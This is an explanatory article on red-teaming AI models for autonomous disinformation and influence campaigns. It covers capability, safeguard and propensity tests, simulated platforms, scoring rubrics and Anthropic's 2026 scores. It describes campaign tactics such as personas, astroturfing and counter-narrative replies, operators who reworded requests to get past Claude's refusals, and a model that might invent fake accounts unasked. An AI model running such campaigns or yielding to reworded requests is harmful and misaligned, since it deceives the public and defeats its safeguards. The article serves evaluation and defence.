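# Red-teaming AI systems for autonomous disinformation and market manipulation campaigns

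## What an influence campaign is and what it means to red-team one

An *influence operation* is an organised attempt to sway opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political movements and commercial firms run these operations, and some now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for part of the work. AI developers and outside researchers use *red-teaming* to learn how much of an operation a model could carry out, preferably before the model is released to the public. Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as an adversary to find out what harm a system can do.

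Definitions of an influence operation vary a little. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) limits the term to deceptive attempts to shape opinion or political outcomes by actors who hide their identity or intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines it more broadly, as efforts to manipulate public discourse with the intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence, and treats concealment as typical but not necessary.

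Neither definition requires anyone to state a falsehood, though influence operations often use *disinformation*, meaning falsehood that someone spreads on purpose. A company that invents fifty residents to post accurate statistics is running an influence operation, while a charity that buys advertisements under its own name is not, even if it exaggerates. In the Russian case, the operators promoted a supposed think tank, and much of the deception was about who was publishing its articles. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the think tank's website and found 34 of them elsewhere on the internet, some under the names of their real academic authors.

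Many influence campaigns rely on *astroturfing*, the use of fake or coordinated accounts to make a message look like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic gives the example of a hundred accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens of one country and all push the same political view for a week.

### The stages of a campaign

Suppose a shipping company wants a coastal town to approve a larger harbour in a referendum, but does not want residents to know that it is paying to persuade them.

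Its operators start by choosing a target audience. Committed opponents are unlikely to change their minds, so the operators choose young tenants who have not followed the debate, and learn that this group worries about rent and steady work. Next they create *personas*, the invented identities behind fake accounts, including a crane operator and a student who hopes to stay in the town after graduating. The crane operator posts about wages, the student replies, and a few more accounts repeat the point, so that a resident scrolling past sees what looks like a conversation among neighbours.

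After a week, the operators review the responses. Real residents reply to posts about wages but not to posts about national trade, and somebody has asked why nobody at the port knows the crane operator. The operators drop the trade argument, write more about wages, retire the crane operator persona and start the cycle again.

Investigators divide the same sequence into finer stages. The DISARM Framework is an open-source catalogue of the tactics used in influence operations. *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*, an overview of the framework, lists its four phases as plan, prepare, execute and assess. Studying the audience is part of planning, and setting up accounts is part of preparation. The results of the assessment phase are used in future plans, which makes the harbour campaign a cycle.

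*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) describes a chain of ten links, from acquiring assets such as email addresses to surviving a takedown. Most earlier chains start with reconnaissance, but this one starts earlier because an operation usually needs disguised accounts before it can look around a social network. Nimmo and Hutchins also point out that an operation can skip some links. For example, Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, used many accounts to post political videos, often without a hashtag or mention that might have drawn attention to the videos.

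Nimmo and Hutchins leave an operation's strategic goal out of the chain because an outside investigator can only guess at it. A tester sets the goal and can record the plans a model writes, and so can grade the model's planning as well as the visible traces.

A market manipulator similarly places misleading orders or spreads misleading messages so that other traders misjudge an asset's value or the demand for it. The manipulator profits when they trade on that mistake.

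### What autonomy adds

In an *autonomous* campaign, a person sets only the goal and a model carries out the stages. The shipping company's manager would write one instruction, to win the harbour vote, and the model would pick the tenants, invent the crane operator, write the posts, detect the awkward question and retire the persona.

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, runs it in a loop and records what it does. The tools might let it open an account, publish a post or fetch the replies. On each pass through the loop, the model receives the result of its last action and chooses the next one.

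*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) simulated this loop with 50 AI agents on an imitation of Twitter/X. Ten of them had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only those ten knew at the start. The other 40 stood in for ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the message and half opposed. Nobody scripted the posts. In every round, each agent decided whether to write a new post or share an existing one, based on the shares and comments its earlier posts had received. The accounts were already in place when the simulation began, so it covered posting, reading and adjusting but not setting up the accounts.

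Writing one false article on request is a much narrower task than running a campaign. The person requesting it still has to decide who should read it, who will appear as its author, where it will go and what to do if nobody notices it. *IO Factory* (2026), which presents a system for simulating campaigns, points out that the same message can have different effects depending on its source, the path it takes, how often people see it and how much they trust it.

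Real cases fall on both sides of this line. The Russian operators whom OpenAI banned used ChatGPT only for isolated promotional posts and built the think tank around those posts by other means. Anthropic found operators who had Claude draw up persona systems, target databases and doctrine manuals, work that would otherwise need a staffed office.

Automation can also be mistaken for autonomy. In a Bangladeshi operation that Anthropic describes as semi-autonomous, one man's program requested fabricated news from Claude in fixed batches, and a second program scheduled the resulting videos for release months ahead. The operation needed little supervision, but a schedule fixed that far in advance prevents the model from adjusting the campaign to the audience's response, which is the part that requires judgement.

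More autonomy doesn't always mean more harm, either. In several of the most serious AI-assisted cyber attacks in the same report, a human directed every step. Anthropic's assessment was that autonomy changed the speed, scale and cost of attacks. For influence operations, this probably means that people who could never have paid a team of writers and account managers could attempt a campaign.

### Red-teaming and its three questions

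Red-teaming came to AI from cyber security. The Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* describes a red team as a group authorized to attack a system as a real adversary would. Red-teaming a chatbot usually means writing prompts to try to make it produce harmful text. In a campaign test, the model can instead play the adversary and target a simulated social platform.

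Red-teamers can test whether a model can run an influence campaign, whether it refuses when asked to run one, and whether it starts one unasked. Each test needs its own set-up and the right version of the model.

A *capability test* measures whether the model can do the harmful task. It calls for a *helpful-only model*, a test version with reduced harmlessness training (the training that teaches a model to decline dangerous requests). A tester could learn very little about ability from the finished model, because a model that refuses the opening instruction scores about zero, the same as one that is willing but incompetent. Anthropic reported a gap between the two versions in April 2026, in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. In one simulated campaign, the helpful-only version met more than half of the success criteria, while the fully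 trained version scored near 0% because it generally refused from the start.

The score of a helpful-only version matters, even though the developer does not release that version, because refusals can fail. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes the operators of a commercial election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. Claude refused them several times, but they negotiated milder wording and went on building towards the same end. A helpful-only score estimates what such operators would gain if every such negotiation succeeded.

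A *safeguard test* measures whether the model refuses when somebody asks for help with a campaign. The tester needs the finished model, preferably with the instructions and monitoring used when it is public, since these can change the result. Anthropic found, for a model it tested later in 2026, that the safety instructions on its chat website improved the handling of harmful requests. The tester also has to check that the model still helps with honest work, because lawful campaigners study audiences and write posts too. The test set in Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) therefore contains 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones.

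A *propensity test* measures whether the model manipulates people when nobody has asked it to. The tester gives it an ordinary goal, such as filling the seats at a public meeting, along with tools that would permit deception, and watches whether it makes up neighbours who are keen to attend. This again requires the finished model that people use, because reducing its harmlessness training could change the behaviour being measured.

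A good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on another. A model might refuse every explicit request for fake accounts and still create a few when told only to win a vote.

### From single texts to whole campaigns

Early red-teaming for disinformation focused on single texts. In October 2023 the Royal Society, the British academy of sciences, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence gave 40 postgraduate students of health and climate science two hours with Llama 2, an open-source model from Meta. The students played several kinds of misinformation actor, from a well-meaning person who passes on bad advice to a coordinated influence operator. They submitted more than 260 of the model's responses, most of which contained apparent misinformation. But even students playing the operator asked only for texts, such as a conspiracy theory with an agenda behind it, and the model had no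 accounts to manage or audience to monitor.

In an early forecast, OpenAI expected language models to make influence operations cheaper and easier to scale, putting them within reach of new actors. Anthropic has red-teamed its models for election misuse since 2023, under the name Policy Vulnerability Testing. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts linked to covert operations and that its services had not significantly increased those operations' audiences.

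Tests that go beyond a single request and answer often use a simulated user who leads the model step by step towards a harmful result over a conversation. This is closer to how a real operator works, though the simulated user still steers the conversation.

Developers began publishing tests of whole campaigns in 2026. Before launching Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested "for the first time" whether its models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. It published results that April and has kept the test in its later evaluations.

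### Execution, concealment and effect

A complete test of a campaign would have to measure execution, concealment and effect. *Execution* is whether the model carries out the steps. *Concealment* is whether the campaign avoids being recognized as one, which means hiding the sponsor, the links between the accounts and, often, the fact that a machine wrote the posts. *Effect* is whether the campaign changes anything among the people it reaches.

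An operation can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Anthropic traced one network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The execution was impressive, but the concealment was weaker, because on one day in September 2025 the supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable response from real readers.

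Execution is the easiest of the three to test, since the harness records every action. To test concealment, someone has to try to detect the campaign, and the result can depend on what they examine. Someone reading one of those articles might well have taken it for local journalism, while an investigator looking at all 70 sites could use the timing as evidence.

Effect is the hardest to measure, and it is unclear what should count as an effect. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Changes in opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, introduce Clemson University research that followed fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president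 through social media and into Google searches. On this account, Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about and seldom what they believe, so a test that only asked an audience about its opinions would miss this effect.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls for more research on AI manipulation under realistic conditions and acknowledges that ethical concerns make such research difficult. To measure the harbour campaign's effect properly, a researcher would have to deceive the residents of a real town before a real vote. Using simulated residents avoids the ethical problem, but their reactions are weak evidence of how real residents would vote.

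## Building a simulated social network for a model to manipulate

Testers run these campaigns on a simulated social network to avoid deceiving real people. The simulation needs accounts, posts and an audience. It also needs defenses against manipulation, such as banning accounts, because a careless campaign would otherwise do as well as a careful one.

### Anthropic's campaign test

Anthropic redesigned its campaign test in July 2026, three months after publishing the first results. The new design appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic used it again in September for Claude Mythos 5.1, and the *System Card* (2026) for that model adds some detail about the audience. The card for the next version, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also has a section on influence campaigns.

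Each run begins with a goal. In the voter suppression scenario, Anthropic directs the model to run an astroturfing campaign that depresses turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the domestic polarization scenario, the model has to find demographic divisions in a society and inflame them with emotional messages suited to each group's culture. The polarization goal is more open because the model has to work out which groups to set against each other, whereas the obvious audience for a campaign against a candidate is that candidate's likely voters.

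The harness connects the model to several simulated social media platforms and gives it tools to create accounts or acquire existing ones, post, and track the campaign's progress. The campaign lasts several weeks, so the model can't finish the task with one good batch of posts and has to keep checking the results and deciding what to do next. Claude also plays the users whom the campaign targets.

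Testers build *friction* into the simulated platforms, meaning obstacles that interfere with the campaign. Anthropic modelled these on the behaviour of real platforms, and they include account bans and rate limits, which cap how often an account can act. If a platform bans the crane operator from the harbour campaign, a weak model might keep scheduling posts for the banned account, while a stronger one would respond to the ban by rearranging the campaign. Friction lets testers tell the two models apart even if both write equally good posts.

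*Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the first version of the test, describes a mock platform that already had moderation and users who pushed back against the campaign. By July, Anthropic believed that both platform defences and influence operators' methods had become more sophisticated, so it made the simulation more demanding.

One change is that the model now has to find a phone number and an email address to create an account. Acquiring such assets is the first link in Nimmo and Hutchins's chain. The requirement also gives the model a reason to protect its accounts, because replacing a banned one takes work. If it could replace every banned account just by asking, testers would learn little about its planning.

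Models can also read the replies to their own posts. The shipping company's model could learn from metrics that a post had attracted little interest, but not that a resident had asked why nobody at the port knew the crane operator. Human operators spend much of their day noticing such remarks and deciding how to respond. A test without replies could cover how a model plans a campaign and posts, but would leave out most of the work of monitoring reactions to its posts.

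In some runs, the operator now sends a message partway through that changes the campaign's objective. For example, the shipping company might lose interest in the referendum after two weeks and want the mayor voted out instead. The crane operator has spent those two weeks talking about wages, and would look odd suddenly speaking as an expert on the mayor. If the objective stayed fixed, a model could do well by writing a sound plan on the first day and following it to the end. Changing the objective tests whether the model can also revise its plan.

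Anthropic also changed how it sets the difficulty of a run. It used to vary the amount of friction, and now uses three tiers of operation size, which differ in the number of personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign. Running three personas for a few days would be mainly a writing task. With thirty personas over a month, the model would also have to keep track of each one's background and what it has said where, and small contradictions would have time to accumulate.

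Size is also easier to relate to real cases, since investigators often publish the number of accounts or websites in an operation, while outsiders have little to compare with a simulated ban rate. But the results no longer show how fast a model's performance falls as a platform tightens its defences, which a platform would want to know when deciding how much to spend on moderation.

The number of runs for each scenario at each tier rose from three to eight, making 48 campaigns per model. An unlucky ban in the first week can affect everything that follows, so chance could strongly influence a result from only three runs. Neither the July nor the September card gives the number of personas in each tier, the rules for banning accounts or the simulated users' instructions. Outside researchers therefore can't rerun the test or tell whether its platforms are stricter or laxer than real ones.

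### Simulators that measure the audience

Anthropic reports a score for how well the model executes the campaign. Academic researchers have built simulators that also measure the effect on the audience, and they publish much more than Anthropic does about how their simulations work. Three of these simulators differ greatly in scale. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, by researchers at the University of Southern California and elsewhere, appeared in October 2025. In May 2026, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues used the DISARM catalogue to design campaigns in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*. *IO Factory* followed in August.

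| Simulator | Accounts | Language model | Runs | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* | 40 ordinary users and 10 campaign agents | Llama 3.3 70B | 3 per setting | Coordination among campaign agents; spread of a hashtag |
| Buitrago López and colleagues | 1,000, of which the campaign controls 0–45% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 per setting | Share of users reached; change in their beliefs |
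| *IO Factory* | 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 campaign agents, plus one run ten times as large | Gemma 4 31B | 13 matched pairs per design | Change in average opinion compared with no campaign |

The Southern California researchers tested how much organisation AI agents need before they behave like a coordinated campaign. They gave the ten campaign agents the same goal in every run and varied what the agents knew about each other. In the simplest setting, no agent knew who else was working towards the goal. In the next, each had a list of its teammates. In the most organised setting, the agents also held a private discussion every five rounds. They received a summary of recent performance, each proposed three recommendations, and a separate agent condensed these into a ranked list of five for everyone to follow.

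The list of names made most of the difference. It raised the share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to other campaign agents' posts from 82% to 96%, and adding private discussions brought no further increase (94%). The discussions did slightly increase re-sharing by ordinary users, who re-shared the average campaign post 0.75 times in the simplest setting, 1.02 times when the agents knew their teammates and 1.19 times when they also held discussions. The number of comments per post and the diversity of the users who engaged with the campaign hardly changed.

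The study's most striking claim is that the agents developed this coordination without being told how. According to the main text, they had no explicit coordination guidelines, but according to the appendix, the prompt with the teammates' names also contained "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the jump from 82% to 96% may therefore come from agents following those instructions. The appendix also describes a random draw that determined which actions the agents took, while the language model supplied the content, so the agents had less control over their behaviour than a real operator would.

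The audience figures also need careful interpretation. Using the campaign's hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with it, as the researchers acknowledge, and the users who adopted it fastest already sympathised with the campaign. Over 80% of these sympathisers used the hashtag after seeing only ten campaign posts, while opponents needed to see many more.

#### Comparing tactics

Buitrago López and colleagues measured reach and belief separately, and used them to compare three tactics. They assembled each tactic from techniques in the DISARM catalogue. All three begin with choosing a target audience and creating fake accounts, and they differ in what the accounts do next:

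- In *narrative release*, the accounts introduce a new story through ordinary posts and replies.
- In *narrative support*, they first watch the discussion to identify its dominant story, then promote that story with posts, replies, likes and shares.
- In *counter-narrative reaction*, they also look for the dominant story, but only reply to posts that express it, with a competing version of events.

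The language model has a limited role here. A person chooses the goal and the tactic, a program with fixed rules and probabilities decides when the accounts act, and the model writes their messages and judges whether other users' posts match the story in question. The researchers therefore call the threat they simulate AI-enabled or hybrid rather than fully autonomous.

Reach is the share of ordinary users who read at least one message from the campaign. To measure belief, the researchers have the language model play each user the campaign reached and answer five questions about the story. It answers once before any exposure and again at four later points, when its prompt also contains the posts that user has read. They compare the first and last sets of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical.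 The divergence measures how far beliefs moved but not in which direction, so they also plot the average level of agreement over time.

Narrative release, which introduces a new story, reached more than 80% of users only when the campaign controlled 30% of the network, far more than a real operation could expect to control. The two tactics that joined existing discussions had much better reach. With 4% of accounts, counter-narrative reaction reached over 90% of users in four runs out of five, and it changed beliefs the most. Narrative support reached nearly everyone but did little to increase agreement with a story that was already spreading on its own.

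The ranking of the tactics is less reliable than it looks because each was tested on a different topic. Narrative release concerned immigration, narrative support concerned China, Europe and the United States, and the counter-narratives concerned the war between Russia and Ukraine. Simulated users may have firmer views on some of these topics than on others. The network also had no moderators or recommendation system, so it did not subject the reply tactic to the kind of friction in Anthropic's test.

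In the runs without a campaign, agreement with the immigration story fell over time, while agreement with the other two stories rose. A simulated population can change its opinions a good deal with nobody manipulating it. A researcher who looked only at the campaign runs could credit the campaign with a shift that would have happened anyway, or fail to notice that a campaign had worked by slowing a decline.

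#### Measuring against a twin

IO Factory deals with this drift by giving every campaign run a twin. Both runs have the same population, platform rules and method of measurement, but only one contains campaign agents and the non-public manager that guides them. The researchers call the difference between the two *directional lift*:

lift = (change in average opinion with the campaign) − (change without it)

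A campaign that aims to reduce trust in an institution has a lift of 0.3 points if average trust falls by 0.5 points with the campaign and by 0.2 points without it.

The campaign has ten phases, starting with reconnaissance and message design and ending with adaptation and evaluation. The current phase determines what the campaign agents may do. During reconnaissance, for example, they study the population but don't post about the campaign. The manager receives progress summaries and sends the agents private guidance, but can't post.

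A post affects opinion in the simulation only if a simulated user, whom the researchers call a civilian, encounters it. A language model acting as judge then rates the post's relevance to the opinion in question, its stance and its persuasiveness, and gives a level of confidence. A fixed formula turns those ratings into a movement on a scale from 0 to 10:

movement = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's update weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

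The repetition weight shrinks each time a civilian sees the same post again, down to a set minimum. The researchers choose an update rate for each opinion. Because the simulator keeps a record at every step, they can trace a shift in the average back to the posts behind it and distinguish a post that nobody saw from one that people saw and ignored.

In one set of runs, campaign agents tried to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects at the same time, and produced lifts of 0.130 and 0.132. In another, they tried to reduce trust in public institutions and produced a lift of 0.336. All three results were statistically significant but small, given that the campaign had one agent for every ten civilians and that about half of the civilians interacted with a campaign agent.

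The researchers also measured what civilians talked about. By the end of the campaign against public institutions, 43% of the civilian posts they measured were about that subject, compared with 4% for the other campaign's two topics combined. They did not count topics in the runs without a campaign, so it is unclear how much of this conversation the campaign started. The run with 100,000 civilians showed that the software works at that scale, but the evidence about opinions comes from the smaller matched runs.

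The formula assumes that a relevant, persuasive message from a trusted source moves opinion, and the researchers set how quickly. If they doubled the update rate, the lift would roughly double even if the campaign stayed the same. The paper says that the lifts do not estimate persuasion in the real world. They are more useful for comparing campaigns under the same assumptions.

### Separating coordination from volume

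A twin run shows whether a campaign made a difference but not which part of it did. Astroturfing relies on the idea that several apparently independent people are more convincing than one. Suppose one simulated town has one fake resident and another has four, and each fake resident posts once a day. If opinion moves further in the second town, the experiment can't show whether the cause was the number of voices or the number of messages, because residents there have also read up to four times as many campaign messages.

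The solution is to match exposure, so that people in both towns see the same number of campaign messages and only the number of apparent sources differs. Similarly, a medical trial might compare one large tablet with four small ones at the same total dose. None of the three simulators makes this comparison. When Buitrago López and colleagues raised the campaign's share of accounts, for instance, they also raised the amount of campaign material.

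Usman and Williamson ran the matched experiment in August and reported it in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026). In each trial, 12 ordinary agents discussed a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI-generated content, for six rounds. From the second round on, every agent saw five posts, exactly one of them from the campaign. In one condition, a single account wrote all the campaign posts. In the other, four accounts wrote their own versions of the same argument, and the software rotated them among the readers. Both conditions delivered 60 views of campaign material per trial, one per agent in each of five rounds.

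Usman and Williamson decided how to analyze the results before looking at them. They used seven small open-weight models, four topics and four random seeds, which gave 112 matched comparisons across 448 trials. They scored opinions from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support) and measured how far the agents' opinions moved in the campaign's direction.

Four sources had no reliable advantage over one. The average difference, measured as four sources minus one, was 0.057 points across the four smaller models (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.125) and −0.040 points across the three larger ones (−0.113 to 0.035). Both intervals include zero and exclude a large benefit from using four sources, at least on average and for agents of this kind.

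Fake accounts could still do harm on a real platform, where operators use many of them partly because they reach more people. Matching exposure deliberately removes that benefit. Usman and Williamson add that a real campaign can tailor its arguments to different groups and exploit people's sense of identity. Their design also leaves out a central feature of astroturfing, because each feed held only one campaign post. No agent ever saw two fake accounts agreeing in the same feed, as a resident would on seeing the student reply to the crane operator.

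The result still usefully corrects a common way of describing the threat. If a simulated campaign with more accounts moves opinion further, the first explanation to check is that more people saw more of its messages. A test that records only how many accounts a model ran could overstate the danger of a large network that hardly anyone reads.

### When language models play every part

All of these experiments share a weakness in that one model plays several roles. In Anthropic's test, Claude runs the campaign and plays its targets. In the Southern California study, a single Llama model wrote the text for all 50 agents. In IO Factory's reported runs, one Gemma model devised the messages, chose the agents' actions, wrote the posts, advised the campaign as its manager and judged how persuasive the posts were.

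When the same language model runs the campaign and plays the voters, the evidence is partly circular, because both roles draw on the same training text for what persuades people. If that text exaggerates how readily voters respond to statistics, the model will fill the campaign's posts with statistics, the simulated voters will respond readily, and the campaign will look like a success. Nothing inside the simulation would reveal the error, and adding another 90,000 simulated voters would only repeat it on a larger scale.

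A simulated audience could instead be harder to manipulate than a real one. Developers train chatbots to be balanced and careful with facts, so a chatbot playing an angry voter may remain more reasonable than a real angry voter would. Studies with human participants are needed to find out whether the simulation is easier or harder to manipulate.

Another problem is that results can depend on which language model is used as the judge. In an exploratory stage before their main experiment, Usman and Williamson tried several ways of measuring whether misinformation had spread among their agents. A keyword search found nothing, although the agents had closely paraphrased the false claims. A measure of similarity in meaning couldn't distinguish posts that endorsed a claim from posts that rebutted it. They then had two language models label the agents' positions. The two agreed on only 43.6% of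 the labels and disagreed about whether the interventions had helped or made things worse, so Usman and Williamson declined to rank the interventions. A study with only one of those judges would have produced a clear answer without revealing that it depended on the choice of judge.

IO Factory uses the same judge in both runs of a pair, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but the judge can still be wrong. If it overrates emotional posts, for instance, it will overestimate an emotional campaign's lift in every pair. The researchers propose checking the judge's ratings against those of human readers.

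Running the same experiment with different models is an easier check, though only a partial one. In the matched-exposure experiment, one of the larger models showed a significant effect in the opposite direction from what we would expect if astroturfing works. Someone who tested only that model might have concluded that using four sources backfires. The main results from each of the other three simulators come from a single model. In preliminary runs with other models, the IO Factory researchers found that their software still worked but that the messages could become more or less specific. Agreement between several models would be more reassuring, but models trained on similar text may share its errors.

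How much the circularity matters depends on what a tester wants to know. Testers can check the record to see whether the model found a phone number, noticed a ban or redirected its personas after a change of objective, and simulated users can't do much to distort those results. Their replies have some influence, because a campaign is easier to run when its audience never becomes suspicious. But if a model loses track of its personas with an undemanding simulated audience, it is unlikely to manage them better with real people.

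Simulated audiences also help researchers choose which explanations to study further. Researchers can rerun the same election with one thing changed, which is impossible with a real electorate. Usman and Williamson see their simulator mainly as a way to rule out or refine theories of a threat before a costly or risky study with people. Their own negative result has the same limits as the positive ones, since small language models might ignore coordinated fake accounts that would sway a human reader.

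Simulated users provide the weakest support for claims about persuasion. Mythos 5.1 did very well in the September test, but Anthropic drew no firm conclusion about how dangerous the model was, citing the simulated audience as one of two reasons. Simulated users can't show whether a person would come to trust the model over time, or whether a change of belief would last. Anthropic is developing a replacement test that it intends to be more realistic on these points.

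## Scoring how much of a campaign the model can run

At the end of a simulated campaign, the tester has a record of every post, account, ban and reply, along with any plans the model wrote down. To compare models, the tester has to reduce this record to a score, usually computed from a list of graded items called a *rubric*.

A rubric for the harbour campaign might include items on whether the model chose a specific audience and gave sensible reasons, and whether the crane operator's life story stayed the same from week to week. Other items could cover how the model responded to a ban, or to the order to target the mayor instead of the referendum. A program can check some of these from the record, such as whether posting resumed after a ban. Others need judgement, such as whether the student and the crane operator sound like two different people, which no simple program can decide.

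Anthropic's current rubric has a maximum of 32 points. Neither the July nor the September card lists the items, so the rubric could have 32 yes-or-no questions or fewer questions worth several points each. With yes-or-no questions, a clumsy recovery from a ban scores the same as a skilful one. Questions worth several points can separate the two, but they depend more on the grader's opinion. When Anthropic redesigned the test in July, it revised the rubrics to make grading more objective and consistent and to tie it more closely to how real operators work, which suggests that the old rubrics left graders more room to disagree.

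### Who grades the runs

Neither card names the grader. A language model probably does at least some of the grading, since each tested model produces 48 long campaigns. Anthropic has a Claude model grade the answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts in a separate test of political even-handedness.

Such a grader makes mistakes, and some of them bias every score in the same direction. For example, if the campaign model writes that it has rebuilt the crane operator's circle of friends, the grader may award the point without checking that the accounts exist. Testers can guard against this by requiring the grader to identify the recorded action that earned each point. A grader may also favour writing that resembles its own, which would be a particular concern if Claude were grading Claude. The choice of grader can change the result, as it did with Usman and Williamson's two judges.

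The obvious check is to have people grade a sample of the same items and see how often they agree with the model. The agreement rate can mislead when most items earn a point, though. Suppose the human and the model each award the point 90% of the time. Even if both did so at random, they would agree on 82% of items:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is zero when two graders agree only as often as chance predicts and one when they always agree:

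kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. As models improve and meet more of the items, chance agreement rises, so observed agreement can rise even if the grader has not become more reliable. Neither card reports a comparison with human graders for the campaign test.

### Eight attempts, one number

Of the eight scores for each scenario at the largest size of operation, Anthropic publishes only the median. To see what that choice does, take eight invented scores for the voter suppression scenario, in ascending order:

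9, 21, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27, 31

| Summary | Value | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 24.5 | Halfway between the fourth and fifth scores |
| Mean | 23.25 | The total, 186, divided by eight |
| Maximum | 31 | The best single run |

The 9 might have come from a run in which the platform banned most of the accounts in the first week. With better luck, the model might have scored 20 in that run, which would have raised the mean to about 24.6 but left the median at 24.5. The median is a sensible choice for comparing models because one unusual run has little effect on it. But the median would also be 24.5 if the best run had scored 27 instead of 31, so a reader who sees only the median can't tell that the model once ran a nearly complete campaign.

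Whether the median or the mean is the better summary depends on who is using the model. For an operator with a single chance, such as the shipping company before its referendum, the median is a fair guide to a typical result. The mean is more useful for estimating the total output of someone who runs campaigns in many towns.

A persistent attacker can keep trying and use the best result, so they get something closer to the maximum. The best of three runs drawn at random from the eight invented ones averages 27.9 points, more than three points above the median. The best of all eight is 31. A maximum therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts, because more attempts tend to produce a higher maximum even if the model is no better.

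Real attackers can't always try again so freely. A simulated town is reset between runs, but in a real one a failed harbour campaign would leave behind banned accounts and suspicious residents. For an operator who gets only a few tries at the same audience, the realistic figure lies somewhere between the median and the maximum.

Anthropic does report results for repeated attempts in another test, on *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A single attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, but an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

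These results also show why testers should measure the success rate over repeated attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for single attempts. If every attack on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵), nearly twice the measured rate. Presumably some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so an attacker who fails once in a hard scenario will probably keep failing there. The same may be true of campaigns. Running a campaign again won't help much if the model failed because it can't keep thirty personas apart, but it could help if the cause was an unlucky ban, which is unlikely to happen every time.

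A comparable figure for campaigns would be the share of runs that reach a fixed score. In the invented data, one of the eight runs reaches 28 points. That would worry a safety team more than the median of 24.5, though a share based on so few runs would be a very rough estimate.

The median is also a rough estimate, so small differences between published medians may be due to chance. If the runs are independent, the range from the second-lowest score to the second-highest has about a 93% chance of containing the median that a tester would find with unlimited runs. In the example, that range is 21 to 27. Anthropic publishes neither the individual scores nor their spread, so outsiders can't calculate the range for a real model.

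The two published medians for each model are also based on only 16 of its 48 runs. The other 32, at the smaller sizes, could help explain a score. A model that gets 30 points with a few personas and 20 with many probably has trouble keeping track of a large operation, while one that gets 20 at every size has a more basic weakness.

### Anthropic's scores in 2026

The scores from April use a different scale. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, they are the average share of 70 success criteria that a model met in each scenario. All models in both tables below are helpful-only versions.

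| Model (April version of the test) | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |

Anthropic scored four models on the redesigned test in July. Three were older models that it ran again for comparison. It added Mythos 5.1 on September 1.

| Model (July version of the test) | Voter suppression, out of 32 | Domestic polarization, out of 32 |
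|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22. Anthropic judged it more capable than Opus 5 on this test and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

Converting the points to percentages does not make the two tables comparable. The July test uses a different rubric and a more demanding simulation, and its scores are medians from the largest operations, while the April scores are averages. Sonnet 5's 18.5 points in the voter suppression scenario would become 58%, just behind Mythos Preview, but a model could easily score quite differently on the two versions.

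The tables suggest that the April and July scales don't match. In April, all three models did better at voter suppression than at polarization, and Opus 4.6 did so by more than 20 percentage points. In July, three of the four models did better at polarization, although the goals of the two scenarios had not changed. The new simulation may have made polarization relatively easier, the new rubric may give more credit for what models do well in that scenario, or the newer models may have different strengths. Anthropic's two sets of results can't separate these explanations.

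Comparisons within a table are safer, but the half-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on voter suppression is far too small to rank them when each figure comes from eight runs. Anthropic calls their scores comparable. The September increase is harder to attribute to chance. Mythos 5.1 beat the best earlier score by 5.5 points on voter suppression and 2.5 on polarization, and it beat its direct predecessor, Mythos 5, by at least five points on both.

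### When most of a campaign is not enough

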